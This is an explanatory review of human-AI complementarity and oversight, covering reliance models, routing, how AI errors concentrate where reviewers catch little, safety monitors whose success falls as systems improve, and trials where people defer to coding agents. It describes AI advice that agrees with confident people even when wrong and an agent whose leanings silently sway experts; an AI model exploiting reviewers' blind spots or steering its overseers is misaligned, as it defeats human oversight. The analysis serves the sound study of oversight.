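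In their model of reliance, a person follows their own judgement if their confidence is above some threshold. Otherwise, the person follows the AI with a probability equal to the AI's rate of agreement with them on the confident cases. If an AI contradicts people on 20% of the cases they feel sure about, they would follow its advice on 80% of the others.

The AI can't affect decisions on the confident cases, so only the error rate on the other, harder cases depends on it. This is

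AI's error rate + disagreement rate × (person's error rate − AI's error rate)

where the disagreement rate comes from the confident cases and both error rates come from the harder ones. The last part is the price of lost trust. It grows as the AI gets better at the hard cases, because ignoring a good adviser costs more than ignoring a mediocre one.

In this invented example, people working alone get 40% of the hard cases wrong.

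| | Specialist AI | Agreeable AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate on hard cases | 10% | 20% |
| Disagreement on confident cases | 50% | 10% |
| How often people follow it on hard cases | 50% | 90% |
| AI mistakes accepted, per 100 hard cases | 5 | 18 |
| People's own mistakes, per 100 hard cases | 20 | 4 |
| Total mistakes, per 100 hard cases | 25 | 22 |

The team does better with the agreeable AI, even though that AI makes twice as many mistakes on hard cases. But most of the team's mistakes are now ones that the AI made and the person accepted. In this model, people are as likely to follow bad advice as good advice, so when they trust the AI more, they reject a smaller share of its mistakes. A change that improves the team's accuracy can therefore make people worse at catching the AI's errors on the cases they find hard.

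People trust an AI less when it disagrees with them, even if it is right. Suppose people are correct on 90% of the yes-or-no questions they feel sure about. An AI that answers all of them correctly will contradict people 10% of the time, and they will trust it less than an AI that copies their mistakes.

Amin and colleagues prove that one model generally can't be best at both agreeing with people and getting hard cases right. Their proof covers logistic regression, a simple kind of model. When the two aims conflict, the accuracy lost on hard cases for each further gain in agreement grows without limit as the model approaches the greatest possible agreement with people.

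The proposed remedy is to train two models. One learns to predict people's answers on cases where they are confident, and the other learns the correct answers on cases where they are not. For each case, the system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident, so it doesn't have to measure how confident the person feels. The theory predicts the largest gains when the two groups of cases are about equally common and need very different models.

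Amin and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of five everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and five breeds of dog, which they often confuse. The team collected 4,644 human labels for 500 pictures and used them to simulate people's answers and confidence on 4,054 test pictures.

| Type of AI | AI alone | Simulated team |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to agree with people | 61.7% | 60.7% |
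| Trained for hard cases | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the team | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, showing the more confident one | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The reported gains of up to 9% over the standard AI and 6% over the single team-trained model are relative, and equal 6.0 and 4.2 percentage points. The experiment used the reliance model to simulate when people would follow the advice, so no one received it. The results show what would happen if people behaved this way, but not whether they do.

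Amin and colleagues stopped training early, when a model reached roughly human accuracy (65%), so that people would still have something to contribute. Yet combining two such models produced an AI that was 82.6% accurate alone, 7.5 points better than when it worked with a person. Some of the gain probably comes from using two partly trained models, while the alternatives used only one. Repeating the comparison with fully trained models and real participants would be useful.

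Even so, the work makes Wilder and colleagues' result less reassuring. People spot errors more easily on cases they know well, but spotting them may lead people to reject good advice on other cases. The proposed remedy also trains one model to agree with confident people even when they are wrong, so it would leave many of their mistakes uncorrected.

### Does the trade-off survive in large models?

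Joint training moved errors in these experiments because the models could not do well on everything. Current language models are much larger than Wilder and colleagues' networks, so the same trade-off may not apply to them.

Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, derived limits on how much less accurate staged training can be than joint training. They measure the flexibility of a class of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For a class with VC dimension d, there is some combination of data and expert for which the error rate of staged training exceeds that of joint training by at least 1/(d + 1). For a straight line dividing points on a page, d is 3, so the worst-case gap is at least 25 percentage points. If d is 999, this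 minimum falls to 0.1 points.

They also prove that, for the most favourable classes of a given flexibility, the gap is at most the router's VC dimension divided by the model's. A very flexible model with a simple router may therefore lose little from staged training. These are worst-case results, but an experiment on small photographs followed the same trend. The simulated expert recognised five kinds of object perfectly and guessed at the other five. The advantage of joint training shrank as the researchers enlarged the model.

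Charusaie and colleagues also found that staged training did better than joint training when people had answered only a small share of the training cases. Joint training can use only the cases that a person has answered. Staged training can train the model on the other labelled cases too, and needs the human answers only for the router.

No one appears to have repeated Wilder and colleagues' comparison using a large current language model. The closest experiments use cascades, in which a small language model answers easy questions and passes the rest to a larger one. In *I Know What I Don't Know*, Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025) trained small models, including the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2B, to be confident when right and unsure when wrong. The harder they pushed Gemma to be unsure about its mistakes, the better it became at passing on the right questions, but the worse it did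 across all questions. They describe image models trained in the same way as having "unlearned" part of the task. This is the kind of capacity trade-off Wilder and colleagues described, although the training did not take into account which questions the larger model was good at.

*Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models* (Wang, Augenstein and colleagues, 2024) reports much less of a trade-off. During training, the researchers ignored any token that both the small and the large model predicted wrongly. The small model did not clearly get worse at language-understanding tasks, and it got better at translation even when used alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that part of the improvement came from removing misleading training data, which would help the model without making it worse at other tasks. The same filter could be risky with a person in place of the large model, because it would remove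 the cases that both the model and the person get wrong, where a reviewer is least likely to catch the model's mistakes.

Training on many languages offers indirect evidence, since the languages compete for a model's limited capacity. *ATLAS* (2025) found only a mild loss in performance from this competition, partly offset because learning one language helps with others. In *English is Not All You Need* (2026), adding languages eventually made a model with 0.6 billion parameters slightly worse at one task, which was using software tools. Models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters showed no similar decline. The comparison is loose because languages may help each other more than unrelated kinds of hard case do, but it suggests that the trade-off shrinks as models get larger.

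Joint training works partly by giving some cases more weight than others, but the effect of this emphasis may not last. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that such weights affect a neural network early in training, but that the effect fades if the network can fit all its training examples. Some common ways of limiting how closely a network fits its data restored part of the effect. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that earlier demonstrations of the problem all used one family of loss functions, so the fading may not be inevitable. It is also unclear how well the finding applies to language models, which learn from far more text than they can fit exactly.

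Developers can also train a language model for complementarity by having it find information that an existing recommendation missed. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to do this in *ComplLLM*. If an image model has already assessed a chest X-ray, for example, the language model searches the radiologist's report for findings that would improve on that assessment. Its reward depends on how much the findings could improve the best possible decision. Guo and colleagues report that this helped both people and other language models make better decisions. But the model supplies evidence and doesn't decide cases, so the experiment can't show where its decision errors would fall.

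The question doesn't arise for staged methods, because they leave the model unchanged. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* proposes this approach for routing queries between language models. In the experiments of *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), the part that learns when to defer receives only the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers.

On this evidence, the capacity trade-off is real in small models and probably weak in large ones, at least on tasks they can already do well. It may still matter on tasks at the edge of a large model's ability, or when developers have few training examples. If the trade-off is weak, there is less reason to fear that complementary training will push a large model's errors towards cases reviewers can't judge, and less reason to expect the favourable shift that Wilder and colleagues found. If developers train a large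 model separately and then pair it with a router, the model will still make whatever mistakes ordinary training left on cases people find hard, and the router will tend to send it those cases.

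## From errors made to errors that survive review

When a router sends an AI system the cases people find hard, review may be the last chance to correct its mistakes. Suppose the system errs on 5% of cases, and reviewers' chance of catching an error, averaged over all cases, is 78%. Multiplying 5% by the 22% chance of missing an error suggests that 1.1% of cases will end in a surviving error. That is correct only if the system errs equally often where reviewers are strong and where they are weak. If it errs more often where they are weak, more errors will survive.

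### Why averages are not enough

On a single reviewed case, an error survives with probability e(x) × (1 − d(x)). Write E[ ] for the average over all cases. Then

surviving errors = E[e × (1 − d)] = E[e] − E[e × d]

The last term, E[e × d], is the rate of errors that reviewers catch. It equals the product of the two averages plus a correction called the covariance, which is positive if e and d tend to be high on the same cases and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low:

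E[e × d] = E[e] × E[d] + Cov(e, d)

Substituting this into the first equation gives

surviving errors = E[e] × (1 − E[d]) − Cov(e, d)

The first term, E[e] × (1 − E[d]), is the estimate from multiplying averages. The covariance corrects this estimate for whether errors fall where reviewers are more or less likely to catch them. Because the equation subtracts the covariance, a negative covariance means that more errors survive than the first term estimates.

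For example, suppose an AI system errs on 10% of one half of its cases and never errs on the other half. Reviewers would catch every error in one half and miss every error in the other. The average error rate is 5% and the average miss rate is 50%, and multiplying them suggests that errors survive on 2.5% of cases. But no errors survive if the AI errs in the half that reviewers can check, and errors survive on 5% of all cases if it errs in the other half. The averages are the same in both situations, and the covariance between the two rates accounts for the difference from 2.5%.

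The catch rate, d(x), already includes any influence the AI's answer has on the reviewer, so the equation doesn't require reviewers to think independently of the AI.

Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, derived the same equation for a program and a second program that checks its output. They warn that the average catch rate over all cases is not the share of errors caught. Weighting the catch rate for each type of case by how common that type is gives the average, E[d]. To get the share of errors caught, evaluators would have to weight each type by how many errors the AI makes on it.

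People still leave out the covariance between human and AI errors. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) considers a researcher who identifies 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that identifies 70%. It multiplies their miss rates, 20% and 30%, and concludes that both will miss the same 6% of hazards. But that share could be anywhere from 0%, if the AI catches everything the researcher misses, to 20%, if it catches none of those hazards.

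### Programs that fail together

This reasoning comes from software engineering. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write several versions of the same program. If each version failed on one input in a thousand, and the failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain why this hope was too optimistic. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee had defined the difficulty of an input as the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it. Even if the teams never communicate, a failure by one version suggests that the input is difficult, which makes a failure by the other more likely. The probability that both fail is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty, a measure of how much it differs between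 inputs. In an invented example from the paper, a version fails on 0.58% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on about 0.003% of inputs, but they do so on 0.37%, roughly 110 times as often.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages. An input that is difficult with one method may be easy with the other, so each method has its own difficulty. If a(x) and b(x) are the two difficulties of input x, then

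probability that both fail = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)

The equation for review has the same form, with the AI's error and the reviewer's miss in place of the two failures. The covariance has the opposite sign only because d(x) measures catches rather than misses.

Covariance, unlike variance, can be negative, so two methods could fail together less often than independent ones would. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Littlewood and Miller looked for this in data from two experiments and found a positive correlation in one and a negative correlation in the other, which was rather contrived. Complementary training could be seen as an attempt to produce a negative correlation by making a model reliable where people are not.

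Reducing the correlation between the partners' errors isn't enough if it makes one partner much worse, because the aim is to reduce the total number of joint failures. Littlewood and colleagues point out that two very different methods can produce more joint failures than two uses of one good method.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the classic 27-version programming experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used the original specification, which describes a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Five coding agents, running 23 language models between them, produced 48 programs that passed an initial test. When these programs were run on a million random inputs, two or more failed together on 429 of them, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Programs from different agents and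 in different programming languages failed on the same inputs, and many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer of three programs, the average number of failures per million inputs still fell from 387 to 131. So a check can be useful even if it tends to fail in the same places as the thing it checks. But the shared failures are a warning about human review, because an ambiguous instruction could mislead both an AI system and the person checking its work.

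### A computer aid for reading mammograms

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied the reasoning to a person working with a machine. They studied a computer aid that marks suspicious features on mammograms before a human reader decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. They observed that an aid could be very useful if it was especially good at detecting the cancers readers find most difficult, even if it was much worse at detecting most others. This argument for complementarity came 17 years before Wilder and colleagues trained a model for it.

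In Strigini and colleagues' first model, the reader searches the images alone and then looks at the aid's marks. A feature goes unnoticed only if both the reader and the aid miss it, so the probability of missing it is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance between their misses. The researchers doubted that readers would work this way. Someone who knows that marks are coming may search less carefully, or may treat a marked feature differently from one they found themselves.

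Their second model therefore lets the aid influence the reader. For each type of cancer, it uses the reader's miss rate when the aid has marked the cancer and the reader's miss rate when it hasn't. They illustrate the model with figures that are realistic in size but don't describe any real product.

| Type of cancer | Share of cancers | Aid misses | Reader misses if aid marks it | Reader misses if aid doesn't |
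|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

Overall, readers miss 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the aid's misses on easy cancers to a tenth lowers that figure only to 18.7%. The same cut on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%, even though those cancers are a ninth as common. A mark from the aid makes little difference to whether readers notice an easy cancer, but a large difference for a difficult one.

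These figures also give a catch rate, which is how often the reader recalls a patient whose cancer the aid missed. The rate is 82% for easy cancers and 10% for difficult ones. It averages about 75% over all cancers, but readers catch only about 54% of the aid's misses because 39% of those misses are difficult cancers.

Strigini and colleagues caution that each type of cancer may contain easier and harder cases, so the reader and the aid might miss the same ones even if the aid doesn't influence the reader. They also caution that figures from a trial may not last, because readers may change their behaviour as they learn how reliable the aid is. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of an operator who fails to react to danger because the computer has raised no alarm. In review, the catch rate could fall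 in the same way when the AI flags nothing.

### An illustration with 1,000 cases

The next example uses invented figures to separate the effect of routing from the effect of complementary training. It has 1,000 cases, and model B is the complementary one.

| | Easy for people | Hard for people |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 800 | 200 |
| People's error rate when deciding alone | 0.5% | 40% |
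| Share of AI errors that reviewers catch | 90% | 30% |
| Model A's error rate | 5% | 5% |
| Model B's error rate | 10% | 2% |

Working alone, people would make 84 errors, 80 of them on hard cases. Model B would also make 84, but 80 of them would be on easy cases. Model A would be the most accurate of the three, with 50 errors.

Each model can either decide every case or decide only the hard ones while people decide the rest. Reviewers check everything the AI decides.

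| Arrangement | AI errors | Caught | Surviving | Share caught | People's own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decides everything | 50 | 39 | 11 | 78% | 0 |
| B decides everything | 84 | 73.2 | 10.8 | 87% | 0 |
| People decide easy cases, A decides hard ones | 10 | 3 | 7 | 30% | 4 |
| People decide easy cases, B decides hard ones | 4 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 30% | 4 |

When A decides everything, its error rate is the same on every case, so the covariance is zero and multiplying the averages gives the right answer. For B, multiplying the averages gives 18.5 surviving errors. The true number is 7.7 lower because B errs mostly where reviewers are strong, which makes the covariance positive. But B also makes 34 more errors than A, so almost the same number survive review with either model. Without routing, complementary training achieves very little here, and reviewers have nearly twice as many errors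 to correct.

When people take the easy cases, the share of AI errors caught falls to 30% for both models. This is because the AI no longer makes the errors reviewers were good at catching, not because reviewers have become worse. Fewer AI errors still survive review. Including the four errors people make themselves, the total stays at 11 with A and falls from 10.8 to 6.8 with B.

In this example, routing lowers the share of errors caught, and complementary training lowers the number that survive on the hard cases. A fall in the share caught is therefore not enough to show that a system has become more dangerous, but it does show that reviewers' past success is a poor guide. A manager who had seen reviewers catch 78% of A's errors when A decided every case might expect about two of its ten remaining errors to survive, but seven would.

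The example fits the evidence against the strong form of the claim, since complementary training never lowers the share of errors that reviewers catch. However, it assumes that reviewers catch 30% of errors on hard cases whichever model makes them. B's few remaining errors might be unusually subtle. Even if reviewers caught none of them, four would survive, compared with A's seven. But a smaller improvement in accuracy would leave less room for a fall in the catch rate.

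The equation also leaves out right answers that reviewers change to wrong ones. When B decides the 200 hard cases, it gets 196 right, and reviewers correct 1.2 of its four errors. If they wrongly overturn more than 0.6% of the right answers, review adds more errors than it removes. This could easily happen on cases that people get wrong 40% of the time. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious might raise the catch rate and still increase the total number of mistakes.

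### When a better model is harder to check

Popov and Strigini argue that a checker's catch rate depends on which errors the system it checks makes. Making the system more accurate can therefore increase the number of errors that get past the checker. In their example, a programmer introduces a rare bug that the checker can't detect while fixing a more frequent one that it always detected. An improvement is certain to help only if it corrects some failures without creating any new ones. Retraining a neural network rarely guarantees this, since the new version may fail on cases that the old one handled correctly.

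In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested whether this happens in practice. They trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved it at five stages of training. A separate safety monitor, which did not learn, detected obstacles with a laser sensor and applied the brakes. They recorded each drive without the monitor until the car crashed or reached its destination, then replayed the crashes with the monitor switched on to see which ones it prevented.

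In normal traffic, training reduced the crash rate without the monitor from 0.95 to 0.29 per kilometre between the first and last stages, but the share of crashes the monitor prevented also fell, from 76% to 57%. The monitor didn't change, but a larger share of the remaining crashes were ones it couldn't prevent.

With twice as many other vehicles on the road, the monitor's success fell enough to outweigh the improvement in driving. Without the monitor, the network from the last stage crashed 26% less often than the one from the second stage, but with the monitor it crashed 18% more often.

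Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. Even the best version of the car was extremely unsafe, and real cars might behave differently. Unlike a fixed monitor, human reviewers can learn to recognise a new kind of error, but they can also relax as errors become rarer.

The same thing could happen in the 1,000-case example. Suppose developers improve A so that it errs on 4% of the hard cases instead of 5%, but reviewers catch only 10% of the errors that remain. The new model makes eight errors and 7.2 survive review, slightly more than the seven that survive with A. In general, an improvement lets more errors survive if the share that reviewers miss rises by a larger factor than the number of errors falls.

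In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes a measure of how well a checker suits a particular system. The measure is the share of the system's own errors that the checker misses, divided by the share of independently planted errors that it misses. If reviewers miss 60% of an AI's own errors but only 30% of planted ones, the ratio is 2, so they are twice as likely to miss an error the AI made as a planted one. Ghanem mainly discusses AI systems that check software written by similar AI systems, but the same argument applies to a person, who can lose their independence by reading the machine's verdict before forming their own view.

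Planted errors alone aren't enough to calculate this ratio. Popov and Strigini warn that the chance of detecting a planted fault may be unrelated to the chance of detecting a real one. Reviewers could do very well on a test with obvious planted errors and still miss the AI's own errors. To calculate the ratio, someone must also know which of the AI's real answers were wrong, including those the reviewers approved.

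### What reviewers' records can hide

In the example so far, the models' true error rates were known. An organisation that relies on its reviewers knows only about the errors they find. On any type of case,

apparent error rate = true error rate × catch rate

Suppose B's true error rate on the hard cases is 20% instead of 2%. It makes 40 errors on the 200 cases. Reviewers catch 12 and 28 survive. The organisation records only the 12 caught errors, an apparent rate of 6%. Its records would look the same if B erred on 6% of the cases and reviewers caught every error.

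The records could still give some warning. If B's true error rate rose from 2% to 20% and reviewers still caught 30% of errors, the apparent rate would rise from 0.6% to 6%. Somebody would probably notice the increase, even though both apparent rates are far too low. A fall in the catch rate is a greater danger. If B still erred on 20% of cases but reviewers became less careful and caught only 15% of its errors, the apparent rate would fall from 6% to 3%. The system would seem to have improved, while the number of surviving errors rose from 28 to 34.

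The same problem can affect the choice between models. Suppose one model errs on 10% of the hard cases and reviewers catch 30% of its errors, while another errs on 20% and reviewers catch 10% of its errors. The recorded error rates would be 3% and 2%, so an organisation that trusts its records would choose the second. On 200 hard cases, 36 of the second model's errors would survive review, compared with 14 of the first's.

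These errors can be found only by checking against ground truth that doesn't depend on the ordinary reviewer, such as a later diagnosis, a mathematical proof or an expert panel's verdict. A second reviewer with the same training is less useful, because a case that is hard for one is likely to be hard for the other, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts.

### When the weak form of the claim holds

The weak form of the claim, that surviving errors are mostly ones reviewers are badly placed to catch, is true under four conditions:

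- **The AI still makes errors on cases where reviewers are weak.** If it makes none there, as in the region of the lymph node slides where pathologists made most of their errors, none can survive.
- **Reviewers catch few of those errors.** A case can be hard to decide but easy to check. If reviewers could catch 95% of errors on the hard cases in the example, only 0.2 of B's four errors would survive.
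- **Few errors survive on the other cases.** When B decides everything, eight of its 10.8 surviving errors are on easy cases, simply because it makes so many errors there. The weak form is then false. It becomes true when people take over the easy cases.
- **No other check finds the errors first.** A laboratory test or a different kind of software might detect what reviewers miss.

Routing makes the third condition more likely, but the weak form can hold without it, because an uneven catch rate is enough. When A decides every case, it errs at the same rate on easy and hard cases, yet seven of the 11 errors that survive review are on hard ones.

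Whether the surviving errors matter depends on what would happen without B. People deciding the 200 hard cases alone would make 80 errors. Even if B errs on 20% of those cases, only 28 of its 40 errors survive review, so patients or customers are still better off with B. If reviewers never overturn right answers and continue to catch 30% of errors, B with review does better than people alone until B's error rate on these cases exceeds 57%.

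That comparison counts every error equally. If B's 28 errors were missed cancers and people's 80 were unnecessary follow-up appointments, people might be the safer choice. The comparison also assumes somebody has measured B's true error rate. An organisation that knows only the apparent rate can't tell how close B is to 57%, because a model that errs on 60% of the hard cases would also have a recorded error rate of 6% if reviewers caught one error in ten.

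Errors that survive review do the least harm when they are rare and reversible, and when nobody treats the reviewer's approval as proof that the answer is correct. If developers train the next model on those approvals, B's 28 surviving errors will be labeled correct in its training data.

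## What reviewers catch when the case is hard for them

The 1,000-case example assumed that reviewers catch 90% of the AI's errors on easy cases and 30% on hard ones. Those rates were invented, and the weak form of the claim depends on real rates being roughly similar. If people could check answers equally well on cases they would get wrong themselves, routing those cases to an AI system would create no special gap in oversight. The experiments so far suggest that people catch fewer errors when they lack the knowledge to decide a case. But the link is weaker than the example assumed, because how many errors people catch also depends on what the AI gives them to check.

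### Comparing and inspecting

A reviewer can catch a wrong answer by comparing it with their own answer or by inspecting it for a flaw. Comparison works only if the reviewer's own answer is correct and they trust it over the AI's. Inspection doesn't require the reviewer to have an answer. For example, a computer can check every step of a formal proof that its user could never have found.

If the two methods work independently of each other, the catch rate on a case is

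d = 1 − (1 − chance of being right alone × chance of standing firm) × (1 − chance that inspection finds the flaw)

"Standing firm" means keeping a correct answer after seeing that the AI disagrees. The figures below are invented.

| Type of case | Right alone | Stands firm | Inspection finds the flaw | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to decide, hard to inspect | 95% | 90% | 10% | 87% |
| Hard to decide, hard to inspect | 40% | 50% | 10% | 28% |
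| Hard to decide, easy to inspect | 40% | 50% | 90% | 92% |

Cases that are hard for people have low figures in the first column by definition. The second column is probably lower too, because people who are unsure defer more easily. The third depends on the kind of error. On a lymph node slide, for example, dismissing a marked false alarm is probably easier than finding a missed cancer.

A reviewer can refute a proof by finding one false step, but can be sure it is correct only after checking every step. Language models write fluent reasons for wrong answers as well as right ones, so a reviewer who has no view of their own and stops checking early will usually have found no error.

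### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

In an early experiment, Bowman and colleagues (2022) let people talk to a language model while answering difficult multiple-choice questions. Together they did better than either the people or the model alone, which seemed to show that people could supervise a model on questions too hard for them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, went back to the transcripts to see how people and the model had done better together.

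On exam-style factual questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Participants did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

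We can't settle this from the transcripts, since people would probably send more messages on harder questions whatever their strategy. But the strategy is enough to make a team more accurate than either member. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions and guesses among four options on the other 70. Alone, they would get about 47 right. A model that is right on 70% of the questions in each group would get 70. If the person answers the 30 they know and copies the model on the rest, the team gets 30 + 49 = 79.

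The person has corrected nine of the model's errors, all on questions where they didn't need the model. The model made 21 errors on the other 70 questions, and the person accepted every one. A better model that knows everything the person knows and gets 63 of the other 70 right would score 93 alone. The team would also score 93, because the person would catch none of the model's seven errors. The strategy raises accuracy only while the person knows things the model doesn't, and the person never has to judge whether an unfamiliar answer is right.

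This explanation covers only part of Bowman and colleagues' results. They also asked people questions about long stories without giving them time to read the full text. Nobody could have known those answers in advance, and Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between the number of messages and accuracy on these questions.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on topics that participants would know very little about. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers.

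In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each discussed four questions with a language model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and the people using it were right 69% of the time, which was significantly worse. Another group, who first read arguments a model had written for both answers, were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone. The extended version, *Confirmation bias* (2025), adds that reading both arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong.

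The main experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They first said how likely they thought each answer was. Then they saw an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

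Before they saw GPT-4's answer, participants' average confidence in the correct answer was equivalent to a probability of about 54%, little better than a coin toss. The questions were hard for almost everyone. Participants' final answers were right on 74% of questions without the research guide and 73% with it. GPT-4 was wrong on 12 of the 48 questions, so participants would have scored 75% by accepting its answer every time. Because they scored about the same, they must have rejected about one right answer for every error they caught.

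On average, the research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. One participant, who had found nothing that disputed a wrong answer, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

Some increase in confidence is reasonable after a search like that. Suppose 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Someone who starts out 75% sure of GPT-4's answer should end up 80% sure if they find no contradiction and 33% sure if they find one. Averaged over all the wrong answers, their confidence should therefore fall to 66%. Whatever the figures, people who correctly judge how much their searches can reveal will become surer of some wrong answers, but not of wrong answers on average. Participants in the experiment did become surer of wrong answers on average, so they probably treated finding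 no contradiction as stronger evidence than it was.

These participants checked at length, although automation bias is often pictured as a failure to check at all. Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Someone who has just read an answer from a usually reliable source will tend to look for support for it, and can find some even when the answer is wrong, because a wrong answer about surgery can contain many true statements.

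The research guide didn't solve this. Experts judged that only 39% of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. People who had the guide moved towards GPT-4's wrong answers as much as people without it, and moved less towards its right ones. The guide made them slightly more sceptical of GPT-4 but didn't help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues tested simple methods on people without specialist training, and say the results provide little evidence about more elaborate methods or expert judges. The models were also much weaker than today's. A stronger model would make fewer errors, but people would also have even more reason to defer to it.

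### Silent defects in code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a programming experiment, comes closest to measuring the catch rate directly. In it, 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it failed an automatic check, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two it had a silent defect: it passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

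One task was to add up a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example supplied with the task might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and a refund of the same amount would, because the balance should be zero.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results, or 39%. The table shows how far they got.

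| Stage reached | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the compulsory check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages. The largest drop comes between the first and second rows. Nearly everyone checked something, but in 23 tasks the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In five tasks, participants had evidence of the defect in front of them but didn't understand what it meant.

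Participants also rarely knew they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers which cases they were unsure about would have revealed very few of these errors.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. The six self-described beginners fixed 16.7%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1% and the seven advanced ones 57.1%. Experience with AI agents had no measurable relationship with success. The difference between skill levels is the best support here for the idea that people catch fewer errors on work they would struggle to do themselves. It is indirect, because Dissanayake and colleagues did not have participants write the same functions unaided. The beginner and advanced groups are also tiny, with beginners fixing two defects out of 12 and advanced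 programmers eight out of 14.

The defect mattered even more than the programmer. Participants fixed 75% of the billing defects but only 8% of those in another task. The researchers had not noticed such a large difference when they piloted the tasks, which suggests that even people who design errors find it hard to predict which ones reviewers will catch.

Two other studies also suggest that expertise matters. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes 20 professionals who used an AI agent to complete a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some speed to examine the agent's work. In interviews for Anthropic's *Discernment toolkit*, users of its Claude models said their knowledge of the subject limited how well they could evaluate Claude's output.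 Anthropic had expected them to say time.

### Deference without a wrong answer

Experts' knowledge may protect them less when they have to make a judgement call. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, each used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to analyse data for an imaginary farming cooperative. They had to recommend whether the cooperative should expand or end an advice programme for farms.

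The analysis involved four choices on which reasonable experts could differ. One, described in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), was whether to measure a farm's output per hectare or per unit of operating cost. For each choice, a secret coin toss determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. According to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (KIberblick, 2026), a German report on the trial, the agent was instructed to switch to the other option if the data clearly favoured it.

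A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, so specialists who ignored the agent would have chosen its option about 50% of the time. They chose it 86% of the time. If nobody deliberately did the opposite of what the agent suggested, about 72% of the choices would have gone the other way had the agent favoured the other option. Specialists who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent favoured the other side.

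The coin toss for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, which was not statistically significant. But the agent could also influence the recommendation through the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, its leanings on those choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. When the specialists explained their decisions, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

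The trial measured deference rather than error detection, since both options were defensible and there was no mistake to catch. An expert who considers two methods about equally good loses nothing by taking a colleague's suggestion, so the trial can't show that the same people would have accepted a wrong method. Working with the agent may even have prevented many mistakes. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 6% of analyses done with the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it.

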